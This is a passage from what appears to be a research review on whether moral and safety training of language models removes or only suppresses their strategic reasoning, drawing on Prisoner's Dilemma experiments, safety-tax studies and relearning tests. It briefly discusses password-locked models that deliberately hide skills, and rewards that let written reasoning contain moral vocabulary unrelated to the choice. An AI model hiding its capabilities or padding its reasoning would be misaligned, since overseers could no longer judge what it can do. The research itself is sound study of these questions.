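The results are averages over five runs. With the game reward, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat nearly 100% of the time. With the deontological reward, it stopped betraying cooperators and began to cooperate in general, even though this reward is 0 for either action after the opponent defects. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

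The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time, yet it still avoided betrayal. The reward may favour this behaviour. In the table, the best policy is to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat. When a model with that policy meets a tit-for-tat partner, both repeat their moves from the made-up round if those moves were the same. If only one of them defected, they take turns defecting. Averaged over the four possible starts, the model cooperates in half of all rounds. The match is only suggestive, because an average over five runs could also come from some runs that mostly cooperated and others that mostly defected.

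When two models learned from each other, the game and deontological rewards gave similar results. Models trained on the other two rewards defected slightly more than they did against tit-for-tat.

### Is constant defection good strategy?

The selfish model plays badly against tit-for-tat. If the partner starts by cooperating, constant defection earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points in five rounds. Constant cooperation earns 15, and cooperating four times before defecting in the last round earns 16. If the partner starts by defecting, these strategies earn 5, 12 and 13 points, respectively.

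The reward explains why training produced this result. Tennant and colleagues define every reward for a single round and don't mention adding up rewards over later rounds. If each answer gets credit only for its own round, the model gets no credit for the 3 points that cooperating brings in the next round. Defecting then earns more reward in every round, and the model learned to defect.

The selfish model therefore solved a series of one-round problems. This reward gave it no incentive to plan ahead, so its play doesn't show whether it can.

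A reward that added up all the points from the current round to the end of the game would fix this, but then a selfish model and a utilitarian one would both cooperate with tit-for-tat, at least until the last round. Researchers would need another partner to tell them apart, such as one that always cooperates. Only the selfish model should exploit that partner.

### Does the moral behaviour carry over to other games?

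Tennant and colleagues gave the actions new names, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection, and had each trained model play five games against a random partner. The model from each training run played ten episodes of each game, with five rounds per episode.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played four games that they had not trained on. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players, but cooperating alone earns nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, both players earn 4 if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

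To show what each game can test, the next table gives the average points per round against a partner who picks each action half the time.

| Game | Own points: cooperate / defect | Joint points: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.5 / 2.5 | 5 / 3 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2 / 2 | 5.5 / 2.5 |
| **Chicken** | 1.5 / 2 | 4.5 / 2.5 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 1.5 / 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
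| **Defective Coordination** | 0.5 / 2 | 1 / 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated essentially always, even in Defective Coordination, the only one of the five games in which a utilitarian does better by defecting. Cooperation there brings a quarter of the joint points that defection would, so the model's behavior suggests a habit of cooperating rather than a concern for welfare. The other four games can't distinguish the two, because a model that cooperates out of habit gets the same joint score, on average, as one that works out what is best for everyone.

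Tennant and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may have learned to favour cooperation because that was always right in training, or it may be unable to use its partner's last move. The second explanation isn't enough by itself, because a model that couldn't use the last move but compared the payoffs would still defect in Defective Coordination, since 4 is more than 1.

The deontological model almost always cooperated after its partner had cooperated and mostly defected after its partner had defected, even in games and with action names that were absent from its training. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a morally trained model still uses part of what strategic reasoning needs, which is to base its choice on what the other player did. The training results offer little evidence about how the model responds to defection, because a model that cooperates with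 a tit-for-tat partner rarely encounters one.

### Names and positions

Other tests suggest that much of what the models learned was tied to the form of the prompt. In one, Tennant and colleagues restored the action names used in training but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperation. The selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so appeared very moral, while the prosocial models appeared less moral than before. The researchers conclude that the models could not reason about the two names once their meanings were reversed.

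A model could appear to reciprocate by just repeating the word its partner used last. Such a model would have passed this test, because repeating the partner's word is never a betrayal, whichever word means cooperation. The prosocial models did worse as a group, which is evidence against pure copying, at least with the training names.

In another test, the researchers changed the order of the payoff table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they reversed both, the selfish model cooperated as often as it had previously defected. The payoffs were the same, so a model comparing them should have kept defecting. The researchers suggest that the models had attached a meaning to the order of the two names in the table. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the selfish model was not trying to maximise its points on that prompt.

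The researchers also removed the payoffs and told the models only that they were playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4". Most models then answered with one of these two names over 80% of the time, and the deontological model was very likely to pick the lower-numbered one. The researchers mention that the model may be applying a cooperative value to any situation that looks like a game, or may simply prefer the lower number. With no payoffs in the prompt, neither action is kind or selfish, so the preference for a number is the simpler explanation.

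When the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models made much the same choices. In a story about two flatmates, each of whom can clean the flat or wait for the other to do it, their choices came closer to chance, though the morally trained models still leaned towards cleaning. This is a weakness, because a shared flat is much closer than a table of points to the situations in which people need morality.

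### Selfish training followed by moral training

In the "unlearning" experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. The model's play became somewhat less selfish. At the end of training, it cooperated less than a model trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes, but the two played similarly in later tests.

These tests show little more than a change in the model's choices. In each, the researchers recorded which action the model picked and compared it with the partner's last move. They did not switch back to the game reward to see how quickly defection returned, or look inside the network. Their view that only the model's priorities shifted may be right, but a model that had lost some of its strategic reasoning could have made the same choices.

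It is also unclear what the model had to unlearn. The selfish phase used the same one-round reward as before. In the tests with swapped names and a reversed table, a model trained on that reward stuck to a word or an order instead of comparing payoffs. The moral phase may have replaced one simple habit with another without affecting any strategic reasoning.

There is also no good baseline, because the original Gemma model could not produce valid action names on the training prompt, even when instructed to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it could find the best move. In one in six of the early training runs, the model also never gave a valid answer, and the researchers excluded those runs.

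One result suggests that the selfish phase had a lasting effect. On a prompt that gave the partner's last move but no payoffs, the purely deontological model cooperated more often than chance. The model trained first on the selfish reward and then on the deontological one defected more often than chance, as the purely selfish model did. This may be because the deontological reward is 0 for either action after a partner's defection, so the moral phase did not directly train the model to change what it had learned to do there. A tendency to defect survived, but that is different from an ability to work out when defection pays.

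### From number games to text

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a language model further from its training task. The model was fine-tuned only on numerical multiplayer games, with no moral language. In other interactive environments, the training reduced its harmful actions by up to 35%. A habit of printing a certain action name can't easily explain this reduction, because those environments are unrelated to the games.

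The transfer appeared after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on pairwise reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the environment matched the model's capability. In a public goods game, each player can put points into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. For example, if four players share a pot that doubles, a player who puts in 1 point gets half a point back, while the group gets 2. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back.

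Tennant and colleagues call their method a promising general solution, but they used the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a pairwise game. Pairwise games failed to transfer in *Pedagogical Games*, which is a reason to doubt that the method is general. Perhaps they failed because a model can do well in a pairwise game by watching for one move by one partner, while in a group there is no single move to watch for. This is a guess, and other differences between the games could matter as much.

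The 35% reduction is the largest, so it describes the most favourable case. It doesn't show what happened to the model's strategic reasoning. The agent may do less harm because it plans as well as before but pursues better goals, or because it has become worse at reaching any goal. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how well the agent still completes harmless tasks that require planning.

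### Rewarding the reasoning as well

The rewards so far depend on what the model does, but *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) also rewards the model's written reasoning. The paper uses 680 dilemmas, each with two options, on which human annotators had disagreed. For each dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the option that fits each of three ethical frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude picked killing him as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the choice for the other two.

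The reward has two parts:

- **Choice:** 3 points if the choice fits the target theory, −1 if it doesn't and −3 if the answer is unclear.
- **Reasoning:** 0.3 points for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list for the theory, up to 2 points.

An and Du capped the second part of the reward so that moral vocabulary can't make up for a wrong choice. A wrong choice with seven listed words earns −1 + 2 = 1 point, while a right choice with none earns 3. But a model that picks the right option for any reason can still earn 2 more points by adding seven listed words, even if they had nothing to do with its decision.

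They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, for each theory. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model generates several answers to the same prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training set had 119 dilemmas on which the theories conflict, and the test set had 50 others.

| Target theory | Score before | Best score during training |
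|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| **Deontological** | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| **Virtue** | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du calculate how closely the model's choices fit each theory, then use a softmax to turn the three results into shares that add up to 1. This can magnify differences, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. The softmax has a temperature setting that controls how much it exaggerates gaps. For example, if a model's choices fit utilitarianism 70% of the time and each of the other theories 40% of the time, a temperature of 0.1 gives a utilitarian score of 0.91.

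The best scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the point in training that scored highest on the test dilemmas. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined. Training for virtue ethics only lowered the score.

The order of the options could explain part of the change. Deontology favours the first option in 74.7% of the dilemmas and utilitarianism in 58.5%, a gap of about 110 dilemmas if these figures cover all 680. This gap can come only from the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagree. A model that always picked the second option in those 171 would make the utilitarian choice at least 64% of the time and the deontological choice at most 36%. This would raise the utilitarian score without any moral reasoning, though apparently not as high as 0.964. Swapping the two options in the test would show how much of the improvement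 depends on their order.

These dilemmas don't require the model to outguess another player over several moves, so they reveal little about its strategic skill. The reward still matters for later tests of that skill, because researchers might look for selfish calculation in the model's written reasoning, among other places. Rewarding moral vocabulary encourages a model to write about duty or welfare whether or not it also works out what would benefit it, which makes the text weaker evidence of what the model can do.

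*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tests rewards for moral actions and moral reasoning separately in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner. One model gets its game points plus a reward for moral actions, as in the combined reward above. Another gets its game points plus half of a 0-to-4 score that a second language model gives its reasoning. The score is based on four criteria, including whether the reasoning follows a moral rule consistently and whether it supports the action. These criteria are harder to satisfy than a word count, though nobody has compared these scores with human moral judgments. The reasoning reward doesn't directly penalize betrayal, so a model that betrays its partner and argues well for it might still score highly.

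### One recipe, two models

The same moral reward led to different behaviour in two small adapters. moralgym, which publishes adapters for open models, trained one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Mistral-7B on the Prisoner's Dilemma with GRPO. The reward is the model's own rescaled points, minus 0.75 if it defects after its partner cooperated. In each episode, the model sees a made-up previous round and makes one move against tit-for-tat. The payoffs and prompt layout change between episodes, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the same position in the table.

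The table gives each trained model's probability of cooperating after each kind of last round.

| Last round | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 | 0.94 |
| **Model cooperated, partner defected** | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Model defected, partner cooperated** | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 1.00 |

Gemma became a strict reciprocator, so its choice must depend on what its partner did. Mistral cooperates almost unconditionally. It defects only after mutual cooperation, 6% of the time, which is the kind of betrayal that the reward penalises. The figures don't include the number of trials, so these defections may be due to chance.

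Mistral's behaviour does not maximise this reward. After a partner defects, defecting carries no penalty and earns more points, so Mistral loses reward by cooperating there. This may be because the partner had cooperated in 75% of the made-up rounds used for training, so a general push towards cooperation raises the reward in most episodes. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Once a model cooperates in all its answers to a prompt, their rewards are equal, and it gets no signal that defecting would sometimes earn more reward.

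Mistral could have ended up ignoring its partner's last move for several reasons, all of which would produce the same row of probabilities. The training may have damaged its ability to find that move in the prompt and keep track of it, which would be a loss of part of its strategic reasoning. Or Mistral may register the move as well as before but cooperate regardless. It may also have ignored the move before the training began, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include the original model.

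Gemma's pattern is therefore better evidence than Mistral's. An answer that changes with the partner's move shows that the model uses that information, but a model could give an unchanging answer whether or not it can use it. Researchers could test Mistral by asking what its partner did last, or by giving it a task in which the right answer depends on that move and no moral rule applies. If it does well, it can still track the move but doesn't use it when choosing. If it fails where the original model succeeds, the training has probably damaged some ability.

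Even Gemma's reciprocity shows only a small part of strategic reasoning. It can come from repeating the partner's last choice without considering the payoffs. It also doesn't involve predicting the partner's next move, which this reward doesn't require. To predict a tit-for-tat partner's next move, a player would look at their own last move, but Gemma's answers don't depend on its own last move.

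## Do morally trained models still reason well about other players?

Researchers can test a model's reasoning about other players by asking it to predict the other player's move, checking whether its own move is a good reply to that prediction, and having it play where no moral rule forbids the profitable move. A version of GPT-4o trained on moral solutions to a game adjusted to the payoffs in a way that a simple habit of cooperating can't explain, but it predicted far more cooperation than people show and rejected offers that would have left both players better off. A version trained on selfish solutions also rejected such offers, so moral training alone can't explain the rejections.

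### When the moral choice depends on a prediction

Under some moral objectives, a model doesn't need to predict what its partner will do, because the prediction can't change its choice. *Homo moralis*, the agent described earlier, puts weight κ on the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does and weight 1 − κ on its actual payoff. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it prefers to cooperate when κ is above 1/3, whatever it expects of its partner, because cooperating always lowers its own payoff by 1 point.

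If the top payoff is 5 instead of 4, the partner matters. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. The agent then values

- cooperation at (1 − κ) · 3p + 3κ, and
- defection at (1 − κ)(4p + 1) + κ.

Cooperation is the better choice when 2κ > (1 − κ)(1 + p), which simplifies to κ > (1 + p)/(3 + p). This threshold rises from 1/3 when the partner is sure to defect to 1/2 when the partner is sure to cooperate. The next table shows the values for an agent with κ = 0.4.

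| Chance that the partner cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

This agent cooperates with people who will probably betray it and betrays people who will probably cooperate. The reason is that betrayal now gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral part of the sum stays the same. (This assumes that the agent must pick one action outright. If it could randomise, it would often do best by mixing the two.)

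A model that cooperates less as its partner becomes more trustworthy is probably predicting what the partner will do and using that prediction to choose its own move. If it were cooperating out of habit, it would treat all partners alike, and if it were reciprocating out of habit, it would cooperate more with the friendly one. The pattern is therefore a useful test of whether the model reasons about other players, even though the behaviour is morally unattractive.

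### GPT-4o learns from solved games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen fine-tune a selfish version of GPT-4o, which they call the rational agent, and a *homo moralis* version with κ = 0.5, which they call the moral agent.

Both agents learned from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to go first, so a plan must cover what to do when moving first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. Each agent's training set had 400 such games with different payoffs between 0 and 100. For each game, a worked answer showed the arithmetic and ended with the best plan, written as three digits. In one example, with payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34, a selfish first mover expects 47.16 points from cooperating and 43.72 from defecting.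 The best selfish plan is to cooperate when moving first and defect in reply to either move, written as "1|0|0".

Every worked answer assumed the same behaviour from the other player: a 33% chance of cooperating when moving first, 28% in response to cooperation, and 11% in response to defection. These are the average expectations of 112 people in an earlier experiment. The training therefore taught the agents to use a forecast of the other player's behaviour without teaching them how to make one.

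Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on six versions of this game, six of the Trust Game and six of the Ultimatum Game, with 50 sessions each. They asked the agents for a plan and for the chance that the other player would cooperate at each point. The table gives average percentages for the sequential dilemma. It includes o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and had no extra training for these games.

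| | Cooperates first | After cooperation | After defection | Expects: first | Expects: after cooperation | Expects: after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30 | 31 | 6 | 33 | 28 | 11 |
| **GPT-4o** | 97 | 98 | 2 | 53 | 67 | 33 |
| **Rational agent** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| **Moral agent** | 98 | 89 | 6 | 85 | 80 | 17 |
| **o3-mini** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The moral agent's predictions about other players are close to its own plan and far from what people do. It put the chance that a first mover cooperates at 85%, though people cooperated 30% of the time and all 400 worked answers gave 33%. The model may have confused two parts of the formula, what the other player will do and what would happen if everyone acted alike. Its forecast would be reasonable if the other player were a copy of the agent, and the prompt didn't specify who the other player was. But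 it predicts people's behavior less accurately than GPT-4o in two of the three situations.

The rational agent always cooperates when it moves first, although its own forecasts imply that defecting would earn more in all six games. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, for instance, they imply about 50 points from defecting and 27.5 from cooperating. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was right. The agent may simply have learned to answer "1|0|0".

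### Does the moral agent calculate?

The game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 gives the best evidence that it does. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 45. If everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second, each gets 10 half the time and 90 the other half, which averages 50. A rule that lets the second mover exploit the first therefore does better when everyone follows it. In this game, the moral agent answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five. (The paper's text gives two of these payoffs as 55 and 20, but its tables have 45 and 15, and only the table's numbers make exploitation the better universal rule.)

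In the same game, a second version of the moral agent, without cues about its identity, defected first, then defected against cooperators and cooperated with defectors in practically every session. This plan doesn't follow from any ordinary idea of kindness or fairness. But if everyone used it, each player would again average 50 points, and with the forecasts used in training, it scores narrowly higher under the formula than every other outright plan. The agent's behavior is therefore hard to explain as a learned preference for cooperative moves.

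In the next game, with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, the moral agent cooperated more than its formula implies it should. It always cooperated when the first mover did, and it estimated a 90% chance that the first mover would cooperate. Since it is the second mover half the time, betrayal would add 0.5 × 0.9 × 35 = 15.75 points to its expected payoff. If everyone betrayed cooperators, it would average 50 points instead of 55, a loss of 5. The formula weights these two effects equally, so betrayal scores higher. Even with the 33% forecast from training, betrayal scores slightly higher.

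GPT-4o's earlier habits may account for this. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula that includes several motives to each agent's choices. The estimated κ rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the moral agent, fairly close to the target of 0.5. The estimate for guilt, a dislike of getting more than the other player, fell from 0.61 to 0.44, although the target was 0. Lu and colleagues caution that such estimates summarise behaviour and don't show what the model computes. Still, the estimates are consistent with the moral agent having learned part of a new objective while keeping an old tendency to be nice.

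A prompt alone did little to change that tendency. Even when told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o still answered cooperation with cooperation in practically every session. In one game, it scored 45 points when it could have scored 90. The prompt described a character but didn't ask for a calculation, so this result is weak evidence about what GPT-4o can work out.

GPT-4o's response to another player's move also depends on how the prompt is worded. It cooperated with defectors 2% of the time when given a prompt adapted for machines, and 95% of the time when given the original instructions for human players. An experimenter who used only the human instructions might have concluded that GPT-4o ignores defection.

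### Accepting an unfair offer

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject an unequal split. Rejecting leaves each player with 10. Accepting a poor offer breaks no obvious moral rule, because both players end up with more than if it were rejected. The responder doesn't need to predict anything, only to see that an offer of 15 is more than 10. Accepting also scores higher under both agents' formulas.

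| Responder's share | GPT-4o accepts | Moral agent accepts | Rational agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 100% | 60% | 24% |
| **20** | 96% | 26% | 14% |
| **15** | 54% | 2% | 0% |

Both agents became worse than GPT-4o at choosing the larger number, and the rational agent, which was trained to be selfish, became worse than the moral one. Fine-tuning on a single game therefore seems a likelier cause of the moral agent's losses than morality, which an experimenter who tested only that agent might have blamed. The rational agent began every plan with 1 in all 18 games, so it may have carried over a pattern of digits that was right in training.

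The answer format may have contributed to the moral agent's rejections. The worked answers in training went through the arithmetic, but the tests capped answers at 20 characters, too few to include it. o3-mini, which can calculate before it answers, accepted every offer. The moral agent might do the same if it could write out its reasoning, so its rejections don't show that it lost the ability to compare 15 with 10.

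In the Trust Game, one player can invest with another, who then returns part of the gain or keeps it all. A selfish player should always keep it all, but the rational agent returned money 55% of the time and the moral agent 88%.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also gave their agents dilemmas about self-driving cars. GPT-4o and both fine-tuned agents always judged it moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed in their ratings, from 0 to 100, of which cars they would buy. The moral agent rated a car that saves the most lives about 66 when riding with a family member and 67 with a coworker. The rational agent rated it 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker.

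The researchers see self-interest in the second pair. But the rational agent would be in the car both times, so if it cared only about itself, it should want a car that protects its passengers. It rated that car 0 with a family member aboard and about 1 with a coworker. The moral agent's ratings were also close to untrained GPT-4o's, which were 66 and 71. These dilemmas are therefore weak evidence about whether either agent pursues its intended goal, and they don't measure how well it predicts others.

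Pricing is a better test because each firm's best price depends on the other's. Two agents sold similar products for 300 rounds and saw recent prices and profits. Each unit cost 1 to produce. Each firm charges about 1.473 in the single-round Nash equilibrium, while their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.925. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another noted that undercutting a rival brings in more customers. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

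| Two copies of | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| **Rational agent** | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| **Moral agent** | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The moral agent charged the least. The researchers call its price of 1.436 consistent with Kantian preferences, but a slightly higher price would score better on both parts of their formula, which are the firm's own profit and the profit it would make if both firms charged the same. When both charge 1.436, each earns about 20.7 per round; at 1.473, each would earn 22.3. One firm could also gain by raising its price alone, to about 1.46. Customers benefit from the low price, but the formula leaves them out, so the price doesn't show that the agent carried its training objective over to a new setting.

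When a moral agent competed with a rational one under the long-run profit prompt, it tended to settle on a price and stay there. The rational agent charged slightly less and earned more. The prices alone don't show whether the moral agent noticed this and kept its price anyway or was slow to respond to its rival.

### Predicting what people do

Few experiments measure how well models predict other players rather than how they play. The largest in this report, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consists of a model with only pretraining and its aligned version, which developers had trained further on examples and human preferences. Because this is ordinary alignment training rather than training that rewards moral play, the results bear on the question only indirectly.

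The researchers gave the models the history of a game up to a point where a person had made a choice, such as accepting an offer. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option and measured how well these probabilities correlated with 10,050 real decisions. In multi-round games, the pretrained model predicted better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The aligned model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

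The split also appeared within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the aligned models won 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round on, they won 4 and lost 82. The pretrained models seem to be better at using the history between the players, including retaliation and broken trust. Aligned models do better where people behave more as textbooks recommend. Their predictions for single-round games were also closer to Nash equilibrium than the pretrained models' predictions, so they could still produce the textbook answer after alignment.

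Shapira and colleagues conclude that the aligned models keep the relevant knowledge but behave differently. They argue that general damage would have made the aligned models worse at everything. That rules out general damage, but the results would look the same if training had harmed only one part of strategic reasoning, the use of a shared history.

Prompting didn't restore the lost accuracy either. When the researchers asked models to predict what a human would do, the pretrained versions still won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. When they asked the models to take a selfish role, the pretrained versions won 100 to 6. If the aligned models still have the knowledge, these prompts didn't bring it out. Brief retraining on human decisions, with a suitable control, would better test whether they do.

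### What safety training costs in reasoning

Alignment training can lower a model's scores on tasks unrelated to morality. Researchers call this the alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss of general performance and mentions losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

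Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss of accuracy in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, using two datasets. The refusals follow a short, fixed thought in one dataset and long reasoning in the other, called SafeChain. Accuracy in the table is averaged over two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

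| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **After reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **Then short refusals** | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **Then SafeChain** | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's accuracy by more than its reasoning training had raised it. But those examples also taught the model to think briefly, and a model that stops thinking early will do badly at hard mathematics even if it could still solve the problems by thinking longer. Accuracy fell less with SafeChain, which fits this explanation, though SafeChain also left the model less safe than the short refusals did. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether asking the model to reason for longer would restore its score, so their results don't show whether the ability was lost.

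The loss may also be avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning tasks together and correct any update where the two conflict.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The change that would most improve safety is (2, −1), and the change that would most improve reasoning is (0, 1). The −1 works against reasoning, so their correction removes it and leaves (2, 0). In general, the correction subtracts only the part of the safety change that points against the reasoning change. If the two don't conflict, it leaves the safety change alone.

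Sun and colleagues report that this removes the safety tax in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical argument holds only for small updates, whose effects are roughly linear, and only for the reasoning that the training tasks measure, here including mathematics and coding. To keep a moral model good at strategy, a developer could apply the same idea by adding games in which no moral rule applies.

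Lu and colleagues' training had little effect on general knowledge. Their fine-tuned model scored 0.37 on short factual questions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. Yet their agents chose 10 points over 15, so a stable score on general tests doesn't show that strategic reasoning is intact.

### Thinking longer, cooperating less

If a cooperative model defects when it has more room to think, an inability to find the selfish move doesn't explain its cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game with four players and a pot that doubles. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut contributions by more than half.

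GPT-4o was therefore capable of at least some selfish reasoning that it did not use by default. But the steps may have encouraged selfishness as well as revealing it. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A fairer comparison would give it equally long reasoning about what is good for the group.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with related models built to reason at length. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

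| Family | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the gap between them may have other causes. Claude is an important exception. It thought at length and still cooperated almost every time, so longer reasoning doesn't always lead to the selfish move. Claude may have found that move and rejected it, or its reasoning may have served another aim from the start.

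A model can also find the selfish move while reasoning poorly about other players. In repeated public goods games, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less and the whole group did worse. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, not how many rounds they would play. Even so, a player who considered how the others would react had reason to contribute more than o1 did.

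### Asking for what a model does not volunteer

A much simpler test is to ask a model for the missing content. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) had three commercial models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) write stories and give practical advice. In 300 answers, he found no solutions that come from nowhere, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. When he asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials.

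The contrast shows that an idea's absence from a model's ordinary answers is weak evidence that the model can't produce it. It doesn't show that alignment training caused the absence, because Shigemura tested no pretrained models for comparison. He also judged all the answers himself. The models may have left out miracles because the requests, such as how to meet a deadline, didn't call for them. Naming divine intervention as a plot device is also easier than writing a story that uses it.

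A morally trained model that can say which move earns the most can still compare payoffs, but it may be unable to plan five rounds ahead or recognise a pattern in an opponent's moves. A harder test would ask both this model and the original to advise another player, whose goal is to score the most points, through a whole game against an unfamiliar opponent.

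## How easily does further training bring suppressed behaviour back?

Further training can bring a suppressed behaviour back with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A fast return suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed, but only if a comparable model that never had the behaviour learns it more slowly. The few experiments that allow this comparison have had mixed results. Small models that had stopped writing plot twists started again faster than a control model learned to write them. But models that had stopped giving harmful answers in most cases gave fewer of them after retraining than an untouched model did after the same training.

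### How a relearning test works

Suppose researchers want to know whether moral fine-tuning has removed a model's skill at a made-up card game in which players score more by exploiting trusting partners. They first train the model to play the game well. Then they train it on a moral reward until it stops exploiting anyone. Finally, they retrain it on the original game, test it every few steps and record how many examples it needs to reach its old score.

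Suppose the model needs 100 retraining examples before the suppressed behaviour returns. The control is a copy of the starting model that skips the first stage but gets the same moral training and the same retraining. If the control needs 1,000 examples, the first model had kept something from the first stage that reduced the number it needed by 900. If the control also needs 100, the game may just be easy to learn, and the fast return is no evidence of suppression. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with using relearning speed as a measure.

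An untouched model is easier to obtain but makes a worse control, because it hasn't practised turning down unfair gains. That practice may make a model slow to learn exploitation, whether or not it once knew how. An untouched model might therefore learn the game as fast as the morally trained model relearns it, even if the morally trained model had kept the whole skill.

### Earlier experiments

In their version of the test, which they call reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues retrained the small network that had switched from counting one letter to counting another. It could count the first letter perfectly again after about 3,000 steps. A control that had only ever counted the second letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to do the same. The network had therefore kept some of what it had learned about counting the first letter, though it still needed two thirds as many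 steps as the control.

Their story-writing models give a similar result on less data. Only two of the six versions of fine-tuning against plot twists brought twists down to the control's level. The models trained with those two versions relearned twists faster than the control. After 300 steps of retraining, 69% and 81% of their stories had a twist, compared with 44% of the control's. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, 69% against 44% means eleven stories against seven. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the new stories, is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls.

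In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested how far retraining on one task brings back others in their password-locked models. They locked a model's coding and mathematics skills, then retrained it on good answers from only one of the two subjects. This also restored much of the other skill, even when each had its own password. Retraining on a subject they had never locked restored much less. The retraining therefore seems to have undone a general habit of answering badly, which is easier than rebuilding each skill.

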